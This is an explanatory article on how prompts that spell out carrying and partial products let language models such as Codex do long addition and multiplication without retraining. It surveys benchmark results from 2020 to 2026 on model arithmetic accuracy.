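# Prompting language models through long multiplication without changing their weights

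## Long multiplication and prompting: the background

Long multiplication is the written method that schools teach for multiplying large numbers. Students multiply one number by each digit of the other, write the results under one another, and add them up. A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge quantity of text to continue whatever text it receives. When asked for the product of two long numbers, it often replies at once with a number that is about the right size but wrong. If the prompt, which is the text the model has to continue, spells out the written method in enough detail, the same model will often get the product right without being retrained.

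### How a language model writes

Models read and write tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a comma, or one or more digits. How a number is split into tokens depends on the model. In *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors in small models, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out that Llama 3 encodes a number of up to three digits as a single token, while Qwen models encode each digit separately. So 367 is one token in Llama 3 and three in Qwen, which matters for a method that works digit by digit.

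To generate text, the model runs all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process for the next token. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass.

The layers calculate with a very large set of numbers called weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights spread over 96 layers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. A prompt changes only the text that the model processes. The prompt and the model's output must together fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. Later models have far larger windows, but a multiplication with every step written out uses them up quickly.

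Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for when a model picks up a task from its prompt, which may contain an instruction, a few solved examples or both. The older way to get a model to do something new is fine-tuning, which does change the weights by training the model further, typically on thousands of examples.

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, includes a small demonstration with three multiplication problems. Without the method in its prompt, the test model gave 299 × 89 as 26911 (it is 26611) and 378 × 64 as 24072 (it is 24192), and got only 952 × 76 right. With a prompt that listed the component skills, such as multiplying two single digits, and used them to work out one product step by step, it got all three right. Three problems are far too few to give a success rate, but they show in-context learning, in which the same weights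 give a different answer because the prompt is different.

### The written method and what it costs

Take 128 × 367. On paper it looks like this:

```
      367
    × 128
    -----
     2936    367 × 8
     7340    367 × 2, moved one place left
    36700    367 × 1, moved two places left
    -----
    46976
```

To multiply 367 by 128, we start with the 8. 8 × 7 is 56, so we write 6 and carry 5. 8 × 6 is 48, and the carried 5 makes it 53, so we write 3 and carry 5. 8 × 3 is 24, and adding the carried 5 makes 29. This gives 2936, the first partial product, which is one number times a single digit of the other. The 2 in 128 stands for 20, so its partial product, 734, moves one place to the left and becomes 7340. The 1 stands for 100, so its partial product, 367, moves two places and becomes 36700.

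The next step is to add the columns. The units give 6 and the tens give 7. The hundreds give 9 + 3 + 7 = 19, so we write 9 and carry 1. The thousands, with that carry, give 2 + 7 + 6 + 1 = 16, so we write 6 and carry 1. The last column gives 3 + 1 = 4.

Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers require n² digit products. That is 9 products for three-digit numbers, 16 for four, 100 for ten and 400 for twenty, not counting the additions that follow. By comparison, adding two n-digit numbers takes n steps, one per column.

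In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small model to do written arithmetic one column step at a time, so the steps in this version of long multiplication can be counted exactly. Multiplying 74,829 by 6,153 involves 20 digit products but takes 56 steps, because the procedure also has to add each product to a running total, write out carries, and move on to the next digit. Multiplying 123,456 by 654,321 takes 96 steps, while adding the same two numbers takes six columns.

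Zero digits make long multiplication easier because they add nothing to the result. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, used this to define a rough measure of difficulty, which multiplies the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36, the measure is 4 × 4 = 16. In their tests of models from several companies, accuracy fell sharply as the measure rose and was often close to zero above 100, the value for two five-digit numbers without zeros.

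### Why a direct answer is harder than a written one

Someone multiplying 128 × 367 on paper has little to remember, because the partial products and carries are written down. A model that must answer at once can't write anything down, so it has to do the digit products, shifts and additions inside its layers, and it has the same number of layers for 3 × 4 as for 74,829 × 6,153. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) suggested that models struggled with such tasks at least partly because they cannot use more computation on a harder problem in a single pass.

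*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that a direct answer of several tokens takes several passes. But each pass produces only finished answer digits, so the text contains no partial products for later passes to add up.

The order of writing is another difficulty. The school method finds the units digit first and works leftwards, but a model normally writes its answer from the left. In 46976, the leading 4 is the 3 of 36700 plus a carry from the thousands column, and the 6 after it includes a carry from the hundreds. The model would therefore have to work out columns further to the right before it could write either digit.

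Models seem to estimate instead, at least in part. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports how two Llama 2 models answered 592 × 392, which is 232064. Both confidently and correctly predicted that the first digit is 2. The last digit would be the easiest for a model using the school method, since it requires only 2 × 2, yet both models produced a 4 in only about 20% of samples. Llama 2 is an old model, but Bolton and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3.5-2B, whose wrong answers were off by just 1.1% on average.

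More training on bare answers does not necessarily fix this. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that models with 2 to 12 layers all stayed below 1% accuracy on products of two four-digit numbers under standard fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the failure to the models not having learned to store earlier results and retrieve them when a later digit needed them.

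The obvious remedy is to let the model write out its working. In 2021 Nye and colleagues did this with a "scratchpad", where the model writes intermediate results in a terse, fixed format before its answer, so that later passes can read them instead of working them out again. They taught this by fine-tuning on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) moved the idea into the prompt. Eight worked examples, with the reasoning in ordinary sentences (the "chain of thought"), were enough for Google's PaLM 540B to set a record on a benchmark of school word problems without further training. The paper's arithmetic tests were all word problems of this kind and did not include long multiplication. In November 2022, *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*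 (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithmic prompt, which shows every step of a procedure on worked examples together with the rule behind it. This combined the scratchpad's explicit steps with the explanations of chain of thought.

Writing out the steps of a multiplication helps a model only if each step is easy enough for it. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that learned to write out its multiplications. It got the digit products and place-value zeros right, but failed when it had to add as many as nine partial products in one line, with no running total. As a result, it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

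### How well models multiply in 2026

The best recent figures for answers with no working come from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, July 2026). They tested thirteen models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers, with reasoning switched off and instructions to reply with only the number. Each prompt began with ten solved examples that showed only question and answer. According to the paper, most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right without reasoning, and even frontier models cannot do five-digit products, but it gives no table for either claim.

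Model accuracy diverges at four digits. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 71.8% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues rightly warn against reading these figures as a ranking. Some models wrote out their working despite being told not to, and the team discarded those replies. This may inflate a model's score by removing harder problems, a risk that affects the figures for both GPT models. Qwen3.5-397B also scored 99.3% through an outside provider but 90.6% when the team ran it themselves.

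Still, the best systems no longer fail at four-digit multiplication, although a University of Chicago article on the experiments above repeats the claim that they do. The five-digit limit may also be out of date. The test stops at GPT-5.5, and a model that misses about 15 four-digit products in a thousand is probably close to managing some longer ones. Small models do much worse. Bolton and colleagues found that Gemma-4-E2B got 40% of two-digit products right and 2.6% of three-digit ones.

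Even when a model shows no working, filler text can change its accuracy. When Baherwani and colleagues put the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.8%, although the numbers were the same for every problem and so gave no information about any of them. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had tried a similar method on word problems, using rows of dots in place of reasoning, and found no benefit. The added tokens may have helped Claude by giving it more room to compute, but Baherwani and colleagues don't attribute the whole gain to this, since the tokens also change what the model attends to.

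Models multiply much more accurately when they can write out their working. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand tested ten models on 120 products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Most were reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer. Output was limited to 32,768 tokens, and the description of the set-up mentions no calculator or code tool. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro got every product right. Other open-weight models were nearly perfect up to ten digits but did worse on longer numbers. At twenty digits, GLM-5.3 got 2 out of 20 right and gpt-oss-120b got 3, mostly because they ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Gemma 4 31B got 5 right, and its other answers at that length were finished but wrong.

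*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check, found no model in May 2025 that could multiply two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 could do it five times out of five. The comparison is a bit unfair to the older models, because the 2025 run marked that problem against a rounded answer.

### What needs explaining

So the strongest reasoning models no longer need to be shown how to do long multiplication. Prompting is still interesting when a model gets a product wrong on its own but right when the prompt includes the method. The prompt may have taught the model something, or it may have brought out a latent capability, one that the weights already supported. Brown and colleagues left this open in 2020, using the term "in-context learning" for both learning a task afresh from the prompt and recognising one from training. When Baherwani and colleagues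 ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it got 0.0% of four-digit products right with no examples and 90.6% with ten. Those examples gave only the answers, not the method, so the model must have drawn on something it had already learned, even if part of the gain came only from answering in the required form. Success with an algorithmic prompt is harder to interpret because the prompt does contain the method.

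Models' failures on long procedures also need explaining, since no single step is hard and every step is written out in the context window. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic procedures to carry out exactly as written. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures, which are about as long as one six-digit multiplication.

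## How an addition procedure is written into a prompt

Long multiplication ends in a column addition, so a prompt that spells out multiplication also needs a reliable way to add. Zhou and colleagues began with addition alone, where the only rule that is easy to get wrong is when to carry. They wrote their prompt in 2022 for Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on computer code. Codex is long out of date, but the prompt is short enough to go through line by line, and the team removed its parts one at a time to see what each contributed.

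### What a short example leaves open

A prompt might show 182 + 376 as a bare scratchpad, with only the digits and the carries. From the right, 2 + 6 makes 8 and the carry is 0. Next, 8 + 7 makes 15 and the carry is 1. Then 1 + 3 and the carried 1 make 5, and the carry is 0. These steps fit the usual rule for carrying, but they fit other rules just as well. A carry might arise whenever one digit is odd and the other even, or always in the second column. The threshold for carrying could also be 13 instead of 10, since the example has no totals between 8 and 15.

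Zhou and colleagues use this same sum to make the point, although the misreadings they list don't fit its digits. In one, two even digits produce a carry, but 2 and 6 are both even and produce none. The argument still holds, because a few examples determine the rule only for a model already biased towards the right one, and the team did not want to rely on that bias.

The team wrote the rule into every step as an equation instead of adding more examples, which would have ruled out only some of the wrong readings. In a later summary of the work, *Teaching language models to reason algorithmically* (2023), Zhou and Sedghi describe the aim as giving the model enough detail to leave no room for misinterpretation.

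### 128 + 367, line by line

The prompt consists of three worked additions followed by the new problem. The first worked addition is 128 + 367.

The prompt starts by turning the numbers into lists, FN=[1,2,8] for the first and SN=[3,6,7] for the second. This separates digits that might otherwise share a token. The team found that commas worked better for Codex than spaces. The prompt then gives the length of each list, 3 and 3, and the larger of the two. It also states that every step will remove one digit from the end of each list.

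The first step repeats both lengths and both lists. It then adds the last digit of each list, 8 and 7, and the carry, which starts at 0. The total is 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, which is more than 10. Dividing 15 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, so 5 becomes the first entry in the answer list, A=[5]. The prompt then uses the equation (15 − 5)/10 = 1 to calculate the carry for the next column, and records it.

In general, if *s* is a column's total, the digit to write is *d* and the carry is *c*:

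*d* = *s* mod 10  
*c* = (*s* − *d*)/10

"Mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. The equation rules out the odd-and-even reading and the second-column reading because the carry depends only on the total.

The remaining steps repeat the same operations on shorter lists:

| Step | Digits left | Total | Digit to write | Carry | Answer so far |
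|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1,2,8] and [3,6,7] | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | 5 | (15 − 5)/10 = 1 | [5] |
| 2 | [1,2] and [3,6] | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 9 | (9 − 9)/10 = 0 | [9,5] |
| 3 | [1] and [3] | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | 4 | (4 − 4)/10 = 0 | [4,9,5] |

After step 3, no digits are left and the last carry is 0, so the prompt marks the process as complete and gives the answer as [4,9,5].

Each step includes a copy of the remaining digits, so it contains everything needed for the next step. The model always takes the last digit of the most recent list, instead of going back to the original numbers and counting along to the right place. When longer tasks overran the context window, the team could delete all the output except the last completed step and have Codex continue from there, which allowed it to finish some of the remaining problems.

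Addition takes only one step per column, but the length of the working grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. For two three-digit numbers, the lists in the steps contain 18 digits in total, counting the answer list. For two 19-digit numbers with a 19-digit sum, they contain 570.

The other two examples cover cases that 128 + 367 does not. In 9980 + 29, the second number runs out of digits halfway, one column adds up to exactly 10, and there are three carries in a row, the last of which becomes the first digit of 10009. In 802 + 7145, the first number is shorter and nothing carries. The first step of this example labels the last digit of [8,0,2] as FN[4], although the list has only three entries, because the label gives the column, not the position in the list. A model that always takes the last digit can ignore the label.

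### The test and its result

Zhou and colleagues ran Codex at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token, and gave it one attempt per question. The answers in the three examples had at most five digits. The 2,000 test questions had answers of 2 to 19 digits, with about 100 questions at each length, so most of the test required length generalisation. The team stopped at 19 digits because the working for longer sums began to overflow Codex's context window of 8,000 tokens.

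At 19 digits, Codex got 90.5% of the sums right with the algorithmic prompt. It got 9.5% right when the prompt showed the same three additions as plain questions and answers. With about 100 questions, the sampling error is roughly three percentage points, far smaller than the 81-point gap. Across all lengths, the paper's error counts imply that about 4% of the answers with the algorithmic prompt were wrong.

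Accuracy also fell with two other prompts as the numbers grew. One was a chain of thought, which the team produced by asking a model to think step by step. It splits one of the numbers by place value, as in 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495. Each step still adds whole numbers all at once, so long numbers remain hard. The other prompt explained carrying in words and formulas but gave no numerical example, and its formulas covered only a three-digit number plus a four-digit one.

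The algorithmic prompt is much longer than the other prompts, and its length alone might have helped. To check this, the team filled a prompt for a task that mixed addition and subtraction with plain solved examples until it was as long as the algorithmic one. Accuracy did not improve. Adding more algorithmic examples did not raise accuracy on addition either.

A prompt can hold both the addition procedure and a closely related one. With two worked additions and four worked subtractions in the same prompt, Codex added about as well as before. Its accuracy on subtractions with 14-digit answers was 65.6%, compared with 16.7% with plain examples.

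When the team put the addition working inside solutions to school word problems, Codex got worse at deciding what to add. Using two copies of the model worked better. One set up the solution and marked the additions, and the other did those additions with the algorithmic prompt. On a small set of word problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4%, and overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of solutions with the right set-up still fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, apparently because of the special markers the first copy had to write.

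### What each part of the prompt contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested which details mattered by removing or replacing them and rerunning the addition test. They report the results as curves and verbal descriptions, so the comparisons below give only the direction and rough size of each effect.

One version of the prompt goes straight from 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 to an answer digit of 5 and a carry of 1, leaving out the comparison with 10, the remainder and the division. The numbers are all still correct, but the prompt no longer shows where the carry came from. Accuracy fell significantly, which supports the initial idea that the carry rule was the ambiguous part.

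Another version picks the third digit from the original list, then the second, then the first, instead of writing out the remaining digits at each step. This also lowered accuracy significantly. The team's explanation is that picking a digit from a changing position is a less common operation than taking the last one. However, copying the lists also introduces mistakes, which appeared in many of the wrong answers.

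Zhou and colleagues also tried Nye and colleagues' scratchpad format as a prompt, without any training. Its second line for 128 + 367 reads "1 2 + 3 6 , 5 C: 1", which records the digits left to add, the 5 and the carry, but not the sum that produced the 5 and the carry. Codex performed very poorly with this prompt. The team suspects that the rigid format stopped it from relying on sums it had memorised, but didn't make the rule clear enough for it to use instead. When they added a little detail, such as the number of digits and the sum 8 + 7 + 0 = 15, accuracy rose a lot, even on numbers longer than those in the examples.

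A version with almost no sentences, only symbols and short labels such as "Len" for length and "Max" for maximum, did slightly worse than the full prompt. Replacing the two labels with the meaningless strings VBZ and UXO lowered performance a bit more. Performance dropped most when the labels had the wrong meaning, such as "Str", which in code usually refers to text, and "Min", for minimum. The calculations were the same in all three versions, so Codex must have used what it already knew about the words as well as the calculations.

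Words with strong meanings have since caused trouble for reasoning models too. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) gave models a table that replaced each digit and sign with a word, followed by an addition written in that code. In one case, 34825 + 6071 became a request to name the capital of France in one word. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated the task as addition. The reasoning model o1 sometimes answered the question about France or a similar request, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes got confused or answered the sentence. A confused model could work out the sum correctly and still give a different final answer. As with the misleading labels in the Codex prompt, the words' usual meanings interfered with the meanings the prompt gave them. The tests used only five different sums at each level of difficulty, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

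### Whether the model follows the prompt

High accuracy does not prove that Codex carried out the procedure in the prompt, because the examples might have cued it to add in a way it had already learned.

Earlier in 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, by Min, Lyu and colleagues, had given good reason to suspect this. The team tested six language models, each in two ways, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. The prompts normally contained 16 solved examples. Replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the real answer options with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the answer directly. Replacing the questions with unrelated text lowered several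 models' scores by 3 to 16 points. So the examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text and answers to expect, and much less by showing which answer went with which question.

Zhou and colleagues made two checks. In the first, they compared Codex's final answers with its working. Whenever the final answer was correct, every step before it was correct too. If Codex had known the sum independently of its working, it should sometimes have given the right answer despite a mistake in the steps. This suggests that it took the answer from its steps. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a hard problem could cause errors in both the steps and an independent guess. A more direct test would be to change a digit partway through the working and see whether the answer changed to match.

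The second check used prompts that contained errors. In each faulty step, the second digit being added is wrong but the total is right. For example, the digits from the lists are 8 and 7, but the step reads 8 + 6 + 0 = 15. Accuracy dropped a little when a minority of the steps contained such an error, and fell to nearly zero when every step did.

The first of these results is similar to what Min and colleagues found with random answers. Scattered errors don't form a consistent wrong rule, and the correct steps still show the right one. The second result differs from theirs. Codex lost almost everything, but when Min and colleagues gave two fairly small models prompts in which every answer was wrong, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct examples in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

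This is probably because models use the examples differently in each task. Once a model knows that the task is to label sentences as positive or negative, it can judge a new sentence without looking at how the examples were labelled. With the addition prompt, Codex imitates the working in the examples, and each step builds on the one before, so an error learned from the prompt affects every column.

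The experiment shows that Codex depended on the content of the steps as well as their layout. If it had used the layout as a cue and done the arithmetic in its own way, consistent errors should have done little harm. The totals in the faulty prompt are correct, so a model that copied the whole pattern would write a digit that is one too small, then a total that is one too large for the digits shown. The two errors would cancel out and the answer would be correct. Accuracy was nearly zero, so Codex usually didn't do this. It may instead have copied the error in the digit but relied on its own arithmetic to add correctly, which would make every column's total too low. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

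Later work makes it more plausible that a model would treat a consistent error as a rule. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave six models examples of addition in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. All six picked up the extra 1 to some degree, and they did better with more examples. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight.

The team then traced much of the extra 1 in another of the models, Gemma 2 9B, to six attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. With 16 examples, the model gave the answer with the extra 1 86% of the time. When the team replaced the six heads' output with their output from an ordinary addition prompt, that fell to 0%, and the model got 100% of the sums right by the normal rules. The examples had added a correction on top of the model's ordinary addition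 rather than replacing it.

### Altered rules and unfamiliar bases

A model can already add, so a correct sum is weak evidence that it learned anything from the prompt. Changing the rules of arithmetic is a stronger test, because the ordinary answer is then usually wrong.

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, did this with nine changes, such as swapping two digits, adding a constant to every result or giving the result in another base. They ran each model with and without a short statement of the rule, and with and without 512 solved examples that showed only the answers. Accuracy in per cent was:

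| Model | Neither | Rule only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 83.5 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 71.4 | 47.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 63.5 | 38.7 | 72.2 |

The scores of about 20% in the first column are no better than a model would get by always giving the ordinary answer, which is correct for about a fifth of the problems. For every model here except GPT-5, one sentence stating the rule helped more than 512 examples of it. Examples leave the rule ambiguous and stating it removes the ambiguity, as Zhou and colleagues saw with the carry. GPT-5 could work out most of the rules from examples, but it still gained nine points when it was also given the rule.

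Qwen2.5 72B did well when it only had to add a constant or change the sign of the result, but poorly when it had to change the base. When the task was to swap digits or reverse their order, it often used ordinary arithmetic instead, even after 512 examples.

Addition in an unfamiliar base tests the carry rule especially closely. In base 8, a column carries when its total reaches eight, so 25 + 16 is 43. The equations in the addition prompt would need only one change, from 10 to 8. The units column here totals eleven, so it leaves 11 mod 8 = 3 and carries (11 − 3)/8 = 1.

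Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. All four did much worse than in base 10, and in some cases accuracy dropped from almost perfect to almost zero. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This suggests familiarity with the base mattered more than how much the carry rule differed from base 10's.

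Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 up to 16 examples with step-by-step working. Of these tests, this is the closest to an algorithmic prompt with a changed rule. The examples narrowed the gap to base 10, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16, and the gains were levelling off by the sixteenth example. In bases 11 and 16, GPT-4 did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.

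When the examples in a prompt show only answers, a model can find a shortcut that looks like base-8 addition. Ye and colleagues found signs that Gemma 2 9B added in base 10 and sometimes adjusted the result. When the units didn't carry in base 8, both bases gave the same answer, and the model correctly left the base-10 sum unchanged in 93 of 100 cases. When the units added to 8 or 9, both digits needed changing, and the model changed both in only 16 of 100. When the units added to 10 or more, only the last digit needed changing, and the model changed only that digit in 14 of 100. A test with mostly carry-free sums would have made the model look competent in base 8.

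A model can also reach a correct answer in another base by a valid method other than the prescribed one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes a model's solution to 66 + 50 in base 7. The model converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, added them to get 83, and converted the sum back to base 7, giving the correct answer, 146. It never had to carry at seven. Checking whether a model followed a prescribed procedure therefore requires reading its steps as well as marking its answer.

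Addition is harder still for models when the digits themselves are replaced. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) swapped the ten digits for arbitrary symbols. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on addition fell from 99.81% to 7.51%, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 98.92% to 16.14%. The prompt for Codex also relies on knowledge of ordinary digits, since it explains what to do with a total of 15 but not how to get 15 from 8 and 7.

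Training in reasoning seems to help models add with symbols in place of digits. Yan and colleagues had another model judge whether the column additions in each solution were correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct solutions fell from 20.4% with digits to 0.1% with symbols. For a version of Llama 8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, the share fell only from 45.5% to 39.6%. But an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, dropped from 89.0% to 19.8%.

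A result from Yan and colleagues seems to contradict the case for algorithmic prompts. When they put the principles of addition into the prompt, along with examples, small models mostly did worse on ordinary numbers. Qwen2.5-7B handled carries correctly in 74.5% of its solutions when given no examples, but in only 38.3% to 55.1% with the three prompts that explained the rules. They concluded that models match patterns rather than apply rules.

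The two findings can both be true. Codex is a different model, and Zhou and colleagues also got poor results on long sums from a prompt that only explained how to add. A model told to "carry the 1" must still work out when the rule applies and to which digits. The prompt that worked writes the rule as a calculation on particular numbers, (15 − 5)/10 = 1, which the model only has to repeat with new ones.

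## The 2022 multiplication prompt and the accuracy it reached

Zhou and colleagues spelled out part of the multiplication and left the model to do the rest from memory. Writing out multiplication the way they wrote out addition would have taken a full step for every digit product. Two n-digit numbers have n² digit products, and Codex's context window had to hold both the worked examples and the working for the new problem.

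### What Codex multiplied from memory

The prompt has Codex multiply each digit of the first number by the whole second number in a single step. In the first worked example, 128 × 367, one of these steps is 8 × 367 = 2936. On paper this takes three single-digit products and two carries, but Codex has to produce 2936 without writing any of them down. The full problem takes three direct products instead of nine single-digit ones, and for two n-digit numbers, it takes n instead of n².

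This only works if the model gets the direct products right. The team tested how well Codex could multiply a single digit by numbers of up to 11 digits without any examples. Accuracy fell drastically once the longer number had more than three digits, so they set three digits as the limit. That limit may have been slightly too high, because according to a caption in the paper, accuracy starts to drop when the answer has more than three digits, and 2936 has four.

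The paper's appendix calls this approach "memorized multiplication". The name fits because all the multiplying happens in the direct products, and the prompt spells out only how to split the numbers, how many zeros to append and how to add the results.

### 2035 × 87, step by step

The second worked example is 2035 × 87. Zhou and colleagues print the full working only for 128 × 367, but the rules it follows are clear enough to reconstruct the rest.

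The prompt splits the longer number into groups of three digits, with any leftover digits at the front. For 2035 × 87, it splits 2035 into 2 and 035, keeps 87 whole, and labels 87 MULVAL. This leaves two smaller problems, 2 × 87 = MUL1 and 035 × 87 = MUL2.

The first takes one direct product, 174. The second takes three. In the prompt's notation, slightly shortened, they are:

```
FN=[0,3,5]. FN[3]=5. 5*87=435. P0=0, append 0 zero: [4,3,5]=ADV1.
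FN=[0,3].   FN[2]=3. 3*87=261. P0=1, append 1 zero: [2,6,1,0]=ADV2.
FN=[0].     FN[1]=0. 0*87=0.   P0=2, append 2 zero: [0,0,0]=ADV3.
```

As in the addition prompt, FN loses its last digit on each line. P0 is the number of zeros to append to shift each partial product to its place value. ADV1, ADV2 and ADV3 are the shifted partial products. The third line adds nothing here because the group starts with a zero.

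Codex then adds the partial products two at a time, using the full column-by-column procedure from the addition prompt. It first adds 435 and 2610 to get 3045, then adds zero, which leaves 3045. Because each addition has only two numbers, the carry is never more than 1. The school layout adds all the rows at once, so a column can carry 2 or more when there are three or more rows.

The last step combines the groups. The first group is three places to the left of the second, so the prompt appends 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 zeros to 174. The final addition is 174000 + 3045 = 177045.

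In general, suppose the longer number splits into *k* groups, *g*₁ to *g*ₖ from left to right, and *B* is the shorter number. The product is then the sum of the terms

(*g*ᵢ × *B*) × 1000^(*k* − *i*)

For 2035 × 87, the terms are (2 × 87) × 1000 and (35 × 87) × 1.

Splitting 2035 keeps the additions within a group short, since the partial products there have at most two extra zeros. It doesn't make the direct products easier, because each is a single digit times 87 either way, and it doesn't save additions, because four partial products always need three. Splitting would be essential if both numbers had more than three digits, because neither could then serve whole as MULVAL. The team avoided this case by testing only products in which at least one number was below 1,000.

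Even with the direct products, the working grows quickly. Codex has to write out two additions with nine columns in total for 128 × 367, but three additions with 18 columns for 5482 × 367, which is 2011894. The extra digit doubles the number of column steps here, and each step also copies out the remaining digits. The tests therefore stopped at seven-digit answers, the longest that fitted into Codex's window.

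### 79.7% at seven digits

The prompt contained the two worked examples, whose answers have five and six digits. The test questions had answers of two to seven digits, with about 100 questions at each length. Zhou and colleagues measured 79.7% accuracy on seven-digit answers, compared with 5.5% for a chain-of-thought prompt, the best alternative they tried. They plot the results for the other lengths but don't give the exact numbers.

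The paper's abstract describes this as roughly a fivefold reduction in errors. The share of wrong answers fell from 94.5% to 20.3%, a factor of 4.7. With only about 100 questions, the true factor could be from about 3.4 to 7.6 because of sampling error alone. The corresponding figure for addition is nine, but it comes from sums with 19-digit answers, so the two are hard to compare.

The chain-of-thought prompt requires the model to recall the same products as the algorithmic prompt, apart from the zeros. It rewrites 2035 × 87 as 2000 × 87 + 30 × 87 + 5 × 87, turns this into 174000 + 2610 + 435, and gives 177045 on the next line. The main difference is that the chain of thought adds the three numbers in one step, while the algorithmic prompt adds them column by column.

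So most of the 74-point gap probably comes from the addition rather than the multiplication. The paper doesn't test this by removing parts of the multiplication prompt, as it does with the addition prompt. Another possible cause is that the chain-of-thought examples don't give a rule for which number to split, so Codex may sometimes have split the wrong one and had to compute harder products.

The 79.7% accuracy is weaker evidence of length generalisation than the addition result. The longest test answers were only one digit longer than the longest example, compared with 14 digits longer in the addition test. One of the two numbers being multiplied was also always short, so a typical seven-digit answer might come from multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one.

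Zhou and colleagues report that Codex correctly split long numbers into several groups, although its examples showed only a single split. But a number with two full groups of three digits has at least six digits, so if the answer has no more than seven, the other number can have at most two. Codex therefore showed this skill only where the multiplication itself was easy.

### When both numbers are long

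Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, tested products of two equally long numbers on ChatGPT. They compared several kinds of prompt, including an algorithmic prompt modelled on the 2022 work and a new design of their own. Their design starts with a short list of basic skills, such as extracting the digits of a number. It then works through two examples in which each step names the skill it uses. All the examples were products of two- or three-digit numbers. Accuracy in per cent was:

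| Digits in each number | Plain examples | Chain of thought | Algorithmic prompt | Skills-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 58 | 54.5 | 68 | 82 |
| 4 | 1 | 13 | 20 | 72 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 48.5 |

The algorithmic prompt reached only 20% accuracy on multiplying two four-digit numbers, even though the products have seven or eight digits, about the same as the longest answers in the 2022 test. This suggests that keeping one number short made the 2022 test a good deal easier than the length of its answers implies.

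The comparison is imperfect because ChatGPT is a different model from Codex, and Chen and colleagues had an interest in their own design doing better. Their version of the algorithmic prompt also helped surprisingly little with addition. It got 90% of seven-digit sums right, compared with 83.5% for plain examples, whereas Codex had got about 96% right across sums of up to 19 digits. Either ChatGPT followed the procedure less well or the new version of the prompt was missing something.

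It is now hard to settle this by repeating the original experiment. Support for Codex was due to end on 23 March 2023, according to a notice quoted in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists 5 July 2024 as the retirement date for code-davinci-002, the version the team used.

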